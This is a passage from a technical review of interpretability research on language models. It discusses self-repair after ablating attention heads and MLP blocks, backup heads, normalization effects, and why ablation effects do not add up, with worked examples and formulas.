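Both papers subtract the average over the vocabulary from every logit, because a shift shared by all tokens doesn't change the prediction. Their measure covers only a head's direct effect on the output. A head that affects the output only through later heads has a direct effect of about zero, so ablating it leaves later components almost no direct effect to restore, however important the head is.

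### Replacement and reduced erasure

Wang and colleagues suspected that training with dropout caused the backup behaviour they saw in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer or MLP block with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's original top answer.

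In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of an input. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Many later MLP blocks lowered the top answer's logit in the intact model, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and lowered it less after the ablation.

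The two responses can produce identical measurements. In this example, a component adds 1 logit, and a single later component reacts to its removal:

| Response | Intact model | After ablation | Fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reduced erasure | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.3 |

In both rows, the component contributes 1 logit directly, ablating it lowers the answer's logit by 0.3, and self-repair makes up the other 0.7. But before the ablation, the two components together added 1 logit to the answer under replacement and only 0.3 under reduced erasure. Telling the cases apart requires looking at what the later component did before the ablation.

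Compensation was strongest at middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92 percent of the variance in compensation. Later attention layers supplied much of the compensation when the ablated layer was early, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from reduced erasure by MLP blocks.

It is odd that models can withstand ablation, since they never undergo it in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor models that still work without them. Their experiments don't test this.

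### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore resample-ablated one head at a time on up to a million tokens of the Pile, a large public training set, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The models showed self-repair for many heads in later layers. The main comparison uses the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, because a head typically has a large direct effect on only a few tokens.

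The repair was usually partial, and it varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, later components sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, so the correct token's logit rose. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects on many tokens, but these effects had no clear relation to how much the logit changed when the head was ablated. An average repair of, say, 70 percent therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much repair occurs on any one token.

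Rushing and Nanda also traced the MLP response to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, they ablated a head shortly before the final MLP block, which has 11,008 neurons. In more than 40 percent of cases, a single neuron offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. The neurons that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, as expected under reduced erasure. Selection could explain part of this pattern, since neurons picked for the largest rise in their contribution to the logit will tend to be ones whose contribution started low.

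The neurons that contribute most to the repair vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Roughly 40 percent of the neurons in a final block changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out, so the contributions of the strongest few repairers can add up to more than the block's total repair.

### Repair by normalization

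Some repair occurs even when no later attention head or MLP block can supply it. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP block of a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization and the unembedding follow a head in the last layer. Ablating some of these last-layer heads still lowered the correct token's logit by less than their direct effect.

The explanation is arithmetic. Let $r$ be the final residual stream, $u$ the direction that the unembedding reads for the correct token, and $S$ the normalization's divisor, which is proportional to the length of $r$ (after subtracting the mean of its entries). Then

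$$\text{logit}=\frac{r\cdot u}{S}.$$

An ablation in the last layer adds some vector $\Delta$ to $r$ and changes the divisor to $S'$. Measured with the old divisor, the head's direct effect changes by $\Delta\text{DE}=\Delta\cdot u/S$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}'=\frac{(r+\Delta)\cdot u}{S'}=\frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit}+\Delta\text{DE}),$$

and subtracting the old logit gives

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

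Take a correct token with a logit of 15, and a head whose removal has a direct effect of −0.5. If the ablation shrinks the divisor so that $S/S'=1.02$, the logit changes by

$$0.02\times15+1.02\times(-0.5)=0.30-0.51=-0.21.$$

The logit falls by only 0.21, although no other component has changed its output. The 2 percent rescaling has little effect on the head's own contribution of 0.5, but it applies to the model's full logit of 15. With a ratio of 1.05, the logit would rise by 0.225. Rushing and Nanda observed such rises when they zeroed a last-layer head in Pythia-160M.

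Whether the divisor shrinks depends on how the head's output $h$ lines up with the rest of the stream. For zero ablation,

$$\|r-h\|^2=\|r\|^2-2\,r\cdot h+\|h\|^2,$$

so the stream gets shorter whenever $r\cdot h$ exceeds half of $\|h\|^2$. This is likely when the head strongly supports the right answer, because other components are probably supporting it too. For another head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, the divisor shrank in 91 percent of cases under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all cases under zero ablation.

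Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They limited each token's figure to between 0 and 100 percent before averaging, because dividing by a direct effect near zero gives absurd values. They offer the 30 percent only as a rough indication that the mechanism matters.

The recovery of the correct token's logit also overstates the recovery of the loss, because normalization rescales every logit, including those of competing tokens. Suppose the only serious competitor in the example has a logit of 12. Without rescaling, the ablation would cut the correct token's lead from 3 to 2.5 and raise the loss by 0.030 nats. With rescaling, the lead falls only to 2.55, and the loss rises by 0.027 nats. Normalization has offset 58 percent of the direct effect on the logit but only about 12 percent of the increase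 in loss. In studies that report loss, normalization's contribution may therefore be much smaller than 30 percent when the main competitors also have high logits.

### Adding up the repair

A more recent analysis divides the repair exactly, on the indirect object identification task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, zeroed "retrieval heads", which attend to the right name and raise its logit. They then split the difference between the direct damage and the actual fall in the margin between the two names into three terms:

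$$\text{repair}=\text{released suppression}+\text{backup response}+\text{normalization}.$$

Zeroing ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from released suppression. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a name that the model is about to predict, and they suppress it less after the ablation. Another 0.51 came from the backup response, which is the net change in the direct contributions of all the other components. The remaining 0.14 came from normalization.

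The copy-suppression heads lowered the margin by 0.41 logits in the intact model, so releasing that suppression could restore at most 0.41 logits unless the heads began to support the right name. As Gupta and colleagues ablated more retrieval heads, the backup response came to account for most of the repair.

The amount of suppression that can be released varies widely between models. It was about 1.1 logits in Pythia-410M and about 0.2 in Pythia-12B. When the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 logits, the smaller model repaired 0.55, which left the margin slightly above its original value, while the larger model's margin fell by 0.38. When the damage was larger, about 0.8 logits, the three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters lost nothing, and the three from 2.8 billion up lost between 0.48 and 0.58. These results come from one task and one trained copy of each model.

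Other components also compensate when retrieval heads keep running with rounded weights. After a deliberately crude rounding to 4 bits, ten heads in Pythia-410M contributed 1.70 logits less, but the margin fell by only 0.54. Self-repair is therefore not just a reaction to the unnatural values that an ablation inserts.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the backup response protects the prediction. They ablated retrieval heads in Pythia-12B while holding selected backup heads at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.30 logits, even though the net response in the attention heads' direct contributions was only 0.07. Summing changes in direct contributions can thus miss much of the responding heads' effect, because some of it passes through later components and some responses cancel in the sum.

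Gupta and colleagues also tested what the backup heads respond to. They removed the retrieval heads' output from the backup heads' input but left it in place for everything else. The backup heads' contributions stayed about the same or fell slightly, and rose only after a full ablation. So the backup heads were probably responding to changes elsewhere in the network, not to the missing input itself.

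### Is anything switched on?

The word "backup" suggests a component that sits idle until another one fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* likewise describes the heads that take over from GPT-2 small's three main name movers as dormant.

Rushing and Nanda had already doubted that these heads are only backups, because they also copy names on ordinary text. They suggested that the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer corrects the remaining error. If an earlier head has already copied the name, a later one therefore contributes less. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input. But they also mention that some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to undergo self-repair.

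*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the later component that compensates for an ablated one already responds to it in the intact model, with a fixed strength. On this account, the ablation changes the later component's input but doesn't switch anything on. A single ablation can't test this, because a switch and a steady response may give the same result once the signal is gone. They differ only in what happens as the signal gradually weakens.

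Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In every model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried slightly more than half of the margin between "true" and "false".

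Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m=\tfrac12(a(x)+a(x'))$ and their difference is $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$. Setting the neuron to any value $v$ then corresponds to a dose

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

The dose is 1 in the intact model and −1 when the neuron takes its value from the partner. At the midpoint, the dose is 0 and the neuron doesn't distinguish the two statements.

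Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, $m=2$ and $\Delta=-2$. Zero ablation sets $v=0$, which gives a dose of −2 and pushes the neuron well past 1, its value on the false statement. For the false statement, $\Delta=2$, so zero ablation gives a dose of +2 and strengthens the correct signal. Zeroing this neuron would therefore not remove its signal from either statement.

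Other replacements also give uneven doses. The mean over a balanced set of statements gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose reached 5.1 in size for some pairs because dividing by a small $\Delta$ makes it large. Resampling from the same task tends to give a dose near +1 if the donor statement is of the same kind and near −1 if it is of the other kind. Averaging the results mixes cases where the signal barely changed with cases where it reversed.

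At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit, such as a neuron or a direction in a head's output, contributed to the right verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core dosed in both runs, and recorded how far the margin fell. A negative contribution means that the unit was opposing the right verdict. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution of unit $r$ roughly followed a straight line,

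$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is its response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

One neuron in the Qwen model has an intercept of −1.79 logits and a slope of −1.16. The line gives −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 with the core at the midpoint, and −0.63 with the core's value swapped. The neuron's contribution is against the right verdict in all three cases, but by 2.3 logits less after the swap than in the intact model. Someone who saw only that change might conclude that the neuron was compensating for the swap.

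### How strong is the evidence for counterweights?

Of 81 later units tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues count these 68 as following the law, but a nonzero slope shows only that a unit responds to the core, not that its response is linear. To test linearity, they fitted lines to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at ½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the same results better, and so did a quadratic curve. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the response is smooth with little curvature, but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear.

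The slopes also appear to be a property of the trained network. Ahmad and colleagues used the weights alone to compute how closely the core's output direction matched the directions that a later unit reads. Units with a closer match tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match does not predict the slope's sign, and it predicts the unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope's size.

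A unit with a negative slope may be increasing its support for the right answer rather than reducing its opposition to it. In the Mistral model, one direction in an attention head supports the right verdict by 0.22 logits on the fitted line when the core is intact, and by 0.39 when the core's value is swapped. Its slope makes it a counterweight, but this increase is closer to replacement than to reduced erasure. The paper shows that these units' response is already present in the intact model, but only some of them also oppose the right answer there.

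The main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, measured at one token, with units chosen because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth. As a check, Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, varying the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Another suppressing head had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled 10.7.

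Five of the seven were heads that earlier work had called backups. This challenges the idea that backups sit idle until needed, although two other backup heads showed no clear response. The third main name mover, 10.0, was also left intact, so a head that becomes active only when all three are removed could have been missed. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out truly dormant components.

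*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that later parts of a model routinely counteract earlier ones. Patrawala and colleagues compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, this pattern was absent early in pretraining and grew over time. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

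That fits a response that is always active better than one that starts only after an ablation. But the pattern doesn't occur in GPT-2, one of the models most studied for self-repair, so it can't explain self-repair in general. Opposition between whole vectors also doesn't show how much of the correct token's logit a layer cancels.

### Why the two normalization figures differ

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the change in a later unit's contribution to normalization, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent of a head's direct effect. To get this limit, they measured the length of the final residual stream with and without the dose, in three of their models. If the intact stream is $g$ times as long as the dosed one, rescaling alone would multiply the unit's contribution by $g$, changing it by

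$$(g-1)E_r(1).$$

For the Qwen neuron, at a dose far outside the natural range, $g$ was 0.89 and the intact contribution was −2.86. Rescaling could explain a change of $(-0.11)\times(-2.86)\approx0.31$ logits, but the observed change was 6.94. Several units also switched from opposition to support at large doses, which a positive multiplier can't cause.

The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. Rushing and Nanda's formula multiplies the correct token's entire logit by the small change in scale, while Ahmad and colleagues multiply the contribution of one unit. Deleting a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream usually shortens the stream. Swapping in the opposite signal may not, and a strong enough opposite signal lengthens it. Ahmad and colleagues say their limit doesn't apply to deletions, so anyone who zeroes a head still has to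 account for normalization, most simply by holding the divisor at its value from the intact run.

### Reading a small loss increase

If other components replaced the missing contribution, a small loss increase says little about what the ablated one did in the intact model. It may have supplied most of the answer. The increase is still the right number for someone who wants to delete only that component, since the replacement will be there after the deletion too. (Whether the model can be said to use a component it can lose so cheaply is a separate question.)

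If the repair was reduced erasure, the small loss increase is a more accurate measure of the intact model's reliance on the component. The component raised the correct answer's logit, a second component cancelled most of that increase, and the loss benefited only from the remainder. The first component was still active. Ablating the second component instead would probably raise the correct logit, and a researcher who looked only at that result might conclude that the second component was harmful, when it may keep the model from becoming overconfident.

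Under the dose account, it is also possible that the ablation never removed the signal. If the replacement carries much the same signal as the original, the loss will barely change, and other components may have had nothing to compensate for. Researchers can check this before any ablation by recording the component's activations on matched inputs and seeing where the planned replacement value falls between them.

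A common defence of ablation is that partial repair changes the sizes of the effects but mostly preserves their order. Rushing and Nanda make this argument for circuit discovery, where the question is usually whether a component matters at all. Components differ greatly in importance. If two heads contribute 2 logits and 0.1 logits, and later components repair 70 percent of the damage from ablating the first and none from ablating the second, the measured effects are 0.6 and 0.1 logits, so the first head still ranks higher.

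The argument is reasonable for heads that far apart, as long as the repair is incomplete. With 96 percent repair, ablating the first head would have an effect of only 0.08 logits, and the head would rank below the second. Rushing and Nanda concede that repair can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow tasks, which is where researchers usually look for circuits. Even moderate repair can misrank components of middling importance, because the amount varies from head to head. The low rank of backup heads under single ablation is a different problem. Many of them contribute little in the intact model, so the low rank describes that model fairly but misses their role in maintaining the behaviour after damage.

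The defence also doesn't extend to comparisons between models. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, removing about 0.8 logits of direct contribution increased the margin by 0.07 in Pythia-410M and reduced it by 0.58 in Pythia-12B. The retrieval heads would seem useless in Pythia-410M and important in Pythia-12B if judged by the ablation effect alone. Reporting the direct effect next to the ablation effect would reveal the discrepancy with almost no extra work, at least for late heads that write straight to the output.

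## Why do the effects of single ablations not add up?

Suppose that a model has a loss of 2 nats, and that components A and B do the same job, so that either of them is enough:

| Redundant components | B intact | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A intact | 2 | 2 |
| A ablated | 2 | 3 |

Ablating either component alone costs nothing, but ablating both costs 1 nat. Now suppose instead that A and B do one job together, and that the job fails if either is missing:

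| Components that work together | B intact | B ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A intact | 2 | 3 |
| A ablated | 3 | 3 |

Ablating either component alone now raises the loss by 1 nat, and so does ablating both. The single effects add up to 2 nats because the sum counts the same damage twice.

Let $\Delta(S)$ be the ablation effect of a set of components $S$. The pairwise interaction is

$$I(A,B)=\Delta(A,B)-\Delta(A)-\Delta(B).$$

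The interaction between components A and B is the loss increase from ablating both, minus the sum of the increases from ablating each alone. It equals the amount by which A's effect grows once B is gone. If A and B are redundant, so that the loss rises by 1 only when both are ablated, the interaction is +1. If they only work together, so that ablating either or both raises the loss by 1, it is −1.

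Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found interactions of both signs between the early MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. Using prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", they measured the model's preference, in logits, for endings above 32 over the others. Ablating block 1 reduced this preference by 0.37, ablating block 2 reduced it by 0.52, and ablating both reduced it by 1.11. That is 0.22 more than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction was +0.22. Between blocks 0 and 1 it was −0.29, as one would expect if block 1 depends on the output of block 0.

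An interaction can also come from the loss function alone. Suppose that a model favours the right token over its only competitor by 6 logits, and that two heads independently contribute 2 logits each. Ablating one head raises the loss by 0.016 nats, while ablating both raises it by 0.124, about four times the sum of the separate increases. In logits, the effects add up exactly, since each ablation lowers the margin by 2 and the two together lower it by 4. The larger increase in loss is real, but it isn't evidence that either head takes over when the other is ablated. Anyone looking for backup heads should therefore measure the interaction in logits too.

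### Larger sets

Pairs aren't always enough. If any one of three components can do a job, ablating one or two of them costs nothing, and all three pairwise interactions are zero. The damage appears only when all three are missing. The general definition of an interaction covers such cases:

$$I(T)=\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,\Delta(R),$$

where the sum runs over all subsets $R$ of $T$, $|T|$ is the number of components in $T$, and $\Delta$ of the empty set is 0. For one component this is the ordinary ablation effect, and for two it is the pairwise interaction. Adding up the interactions of all the nonempty subsets of $S$ gives back the joint effect:

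$$\Delta(S)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq S} I(T).$$

Mathematicians call this a Möbius decomposition. It is exact for any network, but only because it has one term for every set of components that could be ablated. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2\times10^{43}$ sets in all.

### The backup heads

The best-studied case of redundancy is the name movers in GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name to the output in indirect object identification. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues zeroed the three name movers and the eight heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as their backups, separately and together. The table shows how far the logit margin between the two names fell from its value of 2.57 in the intact model.

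| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint effect ÷ sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

The effects nearly add up within each group, and the redundancy is between the groups. Ablating the backup heads has an effect of 0.30 logits when the name movers are intact and 1.02 logits when they have already been ablated. The effects of ablating random sets of 11 heads were roughly additive, so the excess doesn't come simply from ablating many heads at once.

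Ablating the three name movers lowered the margin only to 2.29, although they had directly contributed 2.52 logits. The direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The total contribution of the other 133 heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the backups supplied only about half of the compensation. Some of the rest probably came from copy-suppression heads that stopped lowering the right name's logit.

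### Finding components that matter only after others are gone

Gong and colleagues wanted to find backup heads without testing every combination. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set $S$ that the researcher already considers important, such as the name movers. It measures every other head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ ablated, and ranks the heads by growth:

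$$\text{score}(u)=E(u\mid S\text{ ablated})-E(u\mid\text{intact}).$$

Here $E$ measures how much the logits change when head $u$ is ablated. It is the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so a shift shared by all logits adds nothing to it. For small changes, $E$ is about twice the KL divergence between the intact and ablated models' output distributions.

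The Möbius decomposition explains why two measurements per head are enough. When all of $S$ is ablated together, the change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all the interactions that include that head and at least one member of $S$, so there is no need to compute each interaction separately. The interactions can cancel, however, so a score near zero doesn't prove that a head has no interactions with $S$.

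Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements on the intact model can miss a backup completely. Let $q$ be 1 while the name movers work and 0 after their removal. Let a backup head have activation $b$, normally 1, and let the support for the right answer be

$$q+(1-q)\,b.$$

When $q=1$, the support is 1 for any $b$, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. An irrelevant head with the same activation would give the same measurements, so no score based only on a head's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish the two. But when $q=0$, the support equals $b$, and the answer depends entirely on the backup.

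The proof doesn't cover scores that use other information, and such scores do well in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues evaluated them with the same metric they used to compare replacement values, on which a random ranking gets about 0.5. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name got 0.96 without any ablation, but this requires knowing what a name mover does. Ranking heads by how closely their output strength varied with that of the name movers got 0.93.

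Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the standard importance scores computed on the intact model. Ranking heads only by their effects after the removal, without subtracting their effects in the intact model, scored 0.758. The method's score also depended on the choice of $S$. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the output. With these sets as $S$, the method scored about 0.40, which is worse than chance.

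A method can score high on this measure and still rank many wrong heads near the top. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the eight heads this method ranked highest. The other four heads in its top eight weren't necessarily mistakes, though. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and held all eight selected heads at their outputs from the intact run, the margin fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight documented backups instead.

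The labels are also open to question. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effects after knocking out the name movers, using a 2 percent threshold they called arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Among the other backups, head 10.2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 logits when the name movers were removed, and head 11.2 went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

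Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects instead of direct ones, and replaced outputs with values from single prompts instead of averages, so their results don't contradict the original ones. But they show that whether a head counts as a backup depends on the experiment.

The evidence for conditional co-ablation is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues ran 12 further tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small. In each test, they ablated one group, held the remaining heads, one at a time, at their intact outputs, and recorded how much worse the model became. The method's ranking agreed with this measure of repair in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

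Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models on repeated sequences of random tokens. They started with four induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the current token's earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Each method then chose ten more heads to ablate, and they compared the total damage with that from adding ten random heads. Averaged over model families, the damage was 6.70 times that of the random choice for conditional co-ablation, 4.20 times for single ablation, and 6.86 times for a gradient-based score computed on the intact model. Single ablation chose a more damaging set than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models. Without one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average for conditional co-ablation dropped from 6.70 to 3.55.

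### A single ablation effect already includes interactions

Ablating only one component doesn't avoid interactions, because the rest of the model still affects the result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make this precise for counterfactual ablation, which uses an original prompt and an altered one. Four runs are possible, each giving a margin $Y$:

| | Component's output from the original prompt | Component's output from the altered prompt |
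|---|---|---|
| Rest of the model on the original prompt | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{10}$ |
| Rest of the model on the altered prompt | $Y_{01}$ | $Y_{00}$ |

The ablation effect is $Y_{11}-Y_{10}$. Restoring the component's original output during a run on the altered prompt has the effect $Y_{01}-Y_{00}$, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure effect, because everything that bypasses the component carries only the altered prompt. The interaction is the difference between the two:

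$$\underbrace{Y_{11}-Y_{10}}_{\text{ablation effect}}=\underbrace{Y_{01}-Y_{00}}_{\text{pure effect}}+\text{interaction}.$$

For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the difference can be larger than either effect. The altered prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice.

| Head | Role | Pure effect | Ablation effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Copies the right name | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
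| 9.6 | Copies the right name | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | +1.06 |
| 8.6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.21 | +1.24 |
| 10.7 | Suppresses copying | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.37 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest ablation effect. (The sign convention is the reverse of the one for $I(A,B)$. Here, a helpful head with a negative interaction matters less when the rest of the model has the original information, as a redundant component would.)

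The effect of restoring a component depends on the rest of the model as much as the ablation effect does, so calling it "pure" is somewhat misleading. The difference is that during restoration, the rest of the model is processing the altered prompt. If the two prompts swapped roles, the ablation effect would become the pure one, with its sign reversed. The result is better read as showing that a component has no single effect that holds in every context than as showing that interactions distort an otherwise correct measurement.

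Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove when the interaction is small. It equals

$$\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves the rest of the residual stream at that point, and $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction therefore vanishes if the later computation is linear (apart from a constant) over that region, and it is usually small if the prompts are very similar.

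The measurements fit this. On a subject–verb agreement task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, pure and ablation effects ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With three unrelated names, the correlation in GPT-2 Medium was only 0.15. Of 129 tiny models compiled with Tracr, 99 had practically no interactions, so a method that finds the right circuit in compiled models may fail in trained ones.

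It may seem that a better experiment could remove the interaction, but each obvious remedy fails in a predictable way.

Measuring pure effects instead of ablation effects misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Ranking heads by ablation effect puts all nine of these detectors in the top 26 (the circuit has 26 heads), while ranking by pure effect puts only one there. The altered prompt has no repeated name, so later heads cannot use one detector's restored output while the other detectors produce no signal.

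Using an altered prompt that is more similar to the original makes the interaction small, but it can hide the effects of the same heads. An altered prompt that only swaps the names still contains a repeated name, so all four induction heads in the circuit drop out of the top 26 by ablation effect. One of them, head 5.5, has the second-largest effect when the altered prompt uses three unrelated names.

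The effect of ablating one group of heads can depend on whether another group is intact. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, and ablating them alone lowered the margin by 1.44 logits. Once the circuit has been ablated, they push the output toward the wrong name, so ablating them as well raised the margin by 1.08.

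### Sharing the credit

A different response is to accept that components interact and divide the joint damage among them. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does this by removing the components one at a time in every possible order. A component's value is the average damage at the moment of its removal. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the idea to single neurons in *Neuron Shapley* (2020). In terms of the Möbius decomposition, each interaction is split equally among its members:

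$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, but they can be the same for redundant components as for components that work together. Removing A from the redundant pair raises the loss by 1 nat only if the other component is already gone, whereas removing it from the pair that works together does so only if the other component is still there. Averaged over the two orders, A's value is 0.5 nats in both cases. Someone pruning the model needs to know which case it is, because one member of the redundant pair can be removed without raising the loss, but neither member of the other pair can. Averaging over all orders also gives much of the weight to models that have already lost a large share of their components, where the effects may be a poor guide to the intact model.

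Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, keep the two cases apart. They describe the connections into a component as forming one of three kinds of gate, and illustrate them with a toy transformer with two heads:

| Gate | Output with both heads | Without head 1 | Without head 2 | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
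| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating one connection in an intact run reveals AND gates but misses OR gates, because an OR gate's other connection is still enough to activate it. Restoring one connection in a run where all of them carry altered information does the reverse. Chen and colleagues therefore run both experiments. They assign connections found only by ablation to AND gates, those found only by restoration to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates.

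The gates found in GPT-2 small make sense. In the indirect object identification task, the connections into an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads. AND gates combined inputs from heads with different functions. For example, one induction head needed input both from heads that detect a repeated token and from heads that attend to the previous token. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

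OR gates also help explain why circuit discovery gives unstable results. A search that permanently deletes each connection that seems unnecessary will delete one connection in a redundant pair and then keep the other, which is now necessary. Which one it keeps depends on the order of the search. Faster gradient-based methods score each connection with all the others in place, so they miss both.

The sorting assumes that the ablation and restoration circuits should have equal numbers of connections. If one is too large, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong category. Chen and colleagues' circuits reproduced the model's predictions about as well as ordinary circuits with the same number of connections. Removing their circuits damaged the model more, as expected if those circuits include both halves of redundant pairs.

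Two measurements per component also can't identify every kind of relationship. Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both interact positively with the rest of the model. But ablating head 8.6 makes head 5.5 less helpful, as in an AND gate, while it halves the harm that head 10.7 does, which fits neither an AND gate nor an OR gate.

### Predicting the effect of removing a subset

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, turn additivity into something that can be tested. They call the general task component modelling: building a simple function that predicts a network's output after any given set of components is ablated. Their version is linear. It gives each component a weight $w_i$ and predicts

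$$\text{output}\approx b+\sum_{i\text{ not ablated}}w_i.$$

The weights for one input come from ablating thousands of random subsets of components by setting their parameters to zero, recording the margin for the correct answer each time, and fitting a linear regression. Each weight is roughly the average effect of removing that component when a random few percent of the others are also removed.

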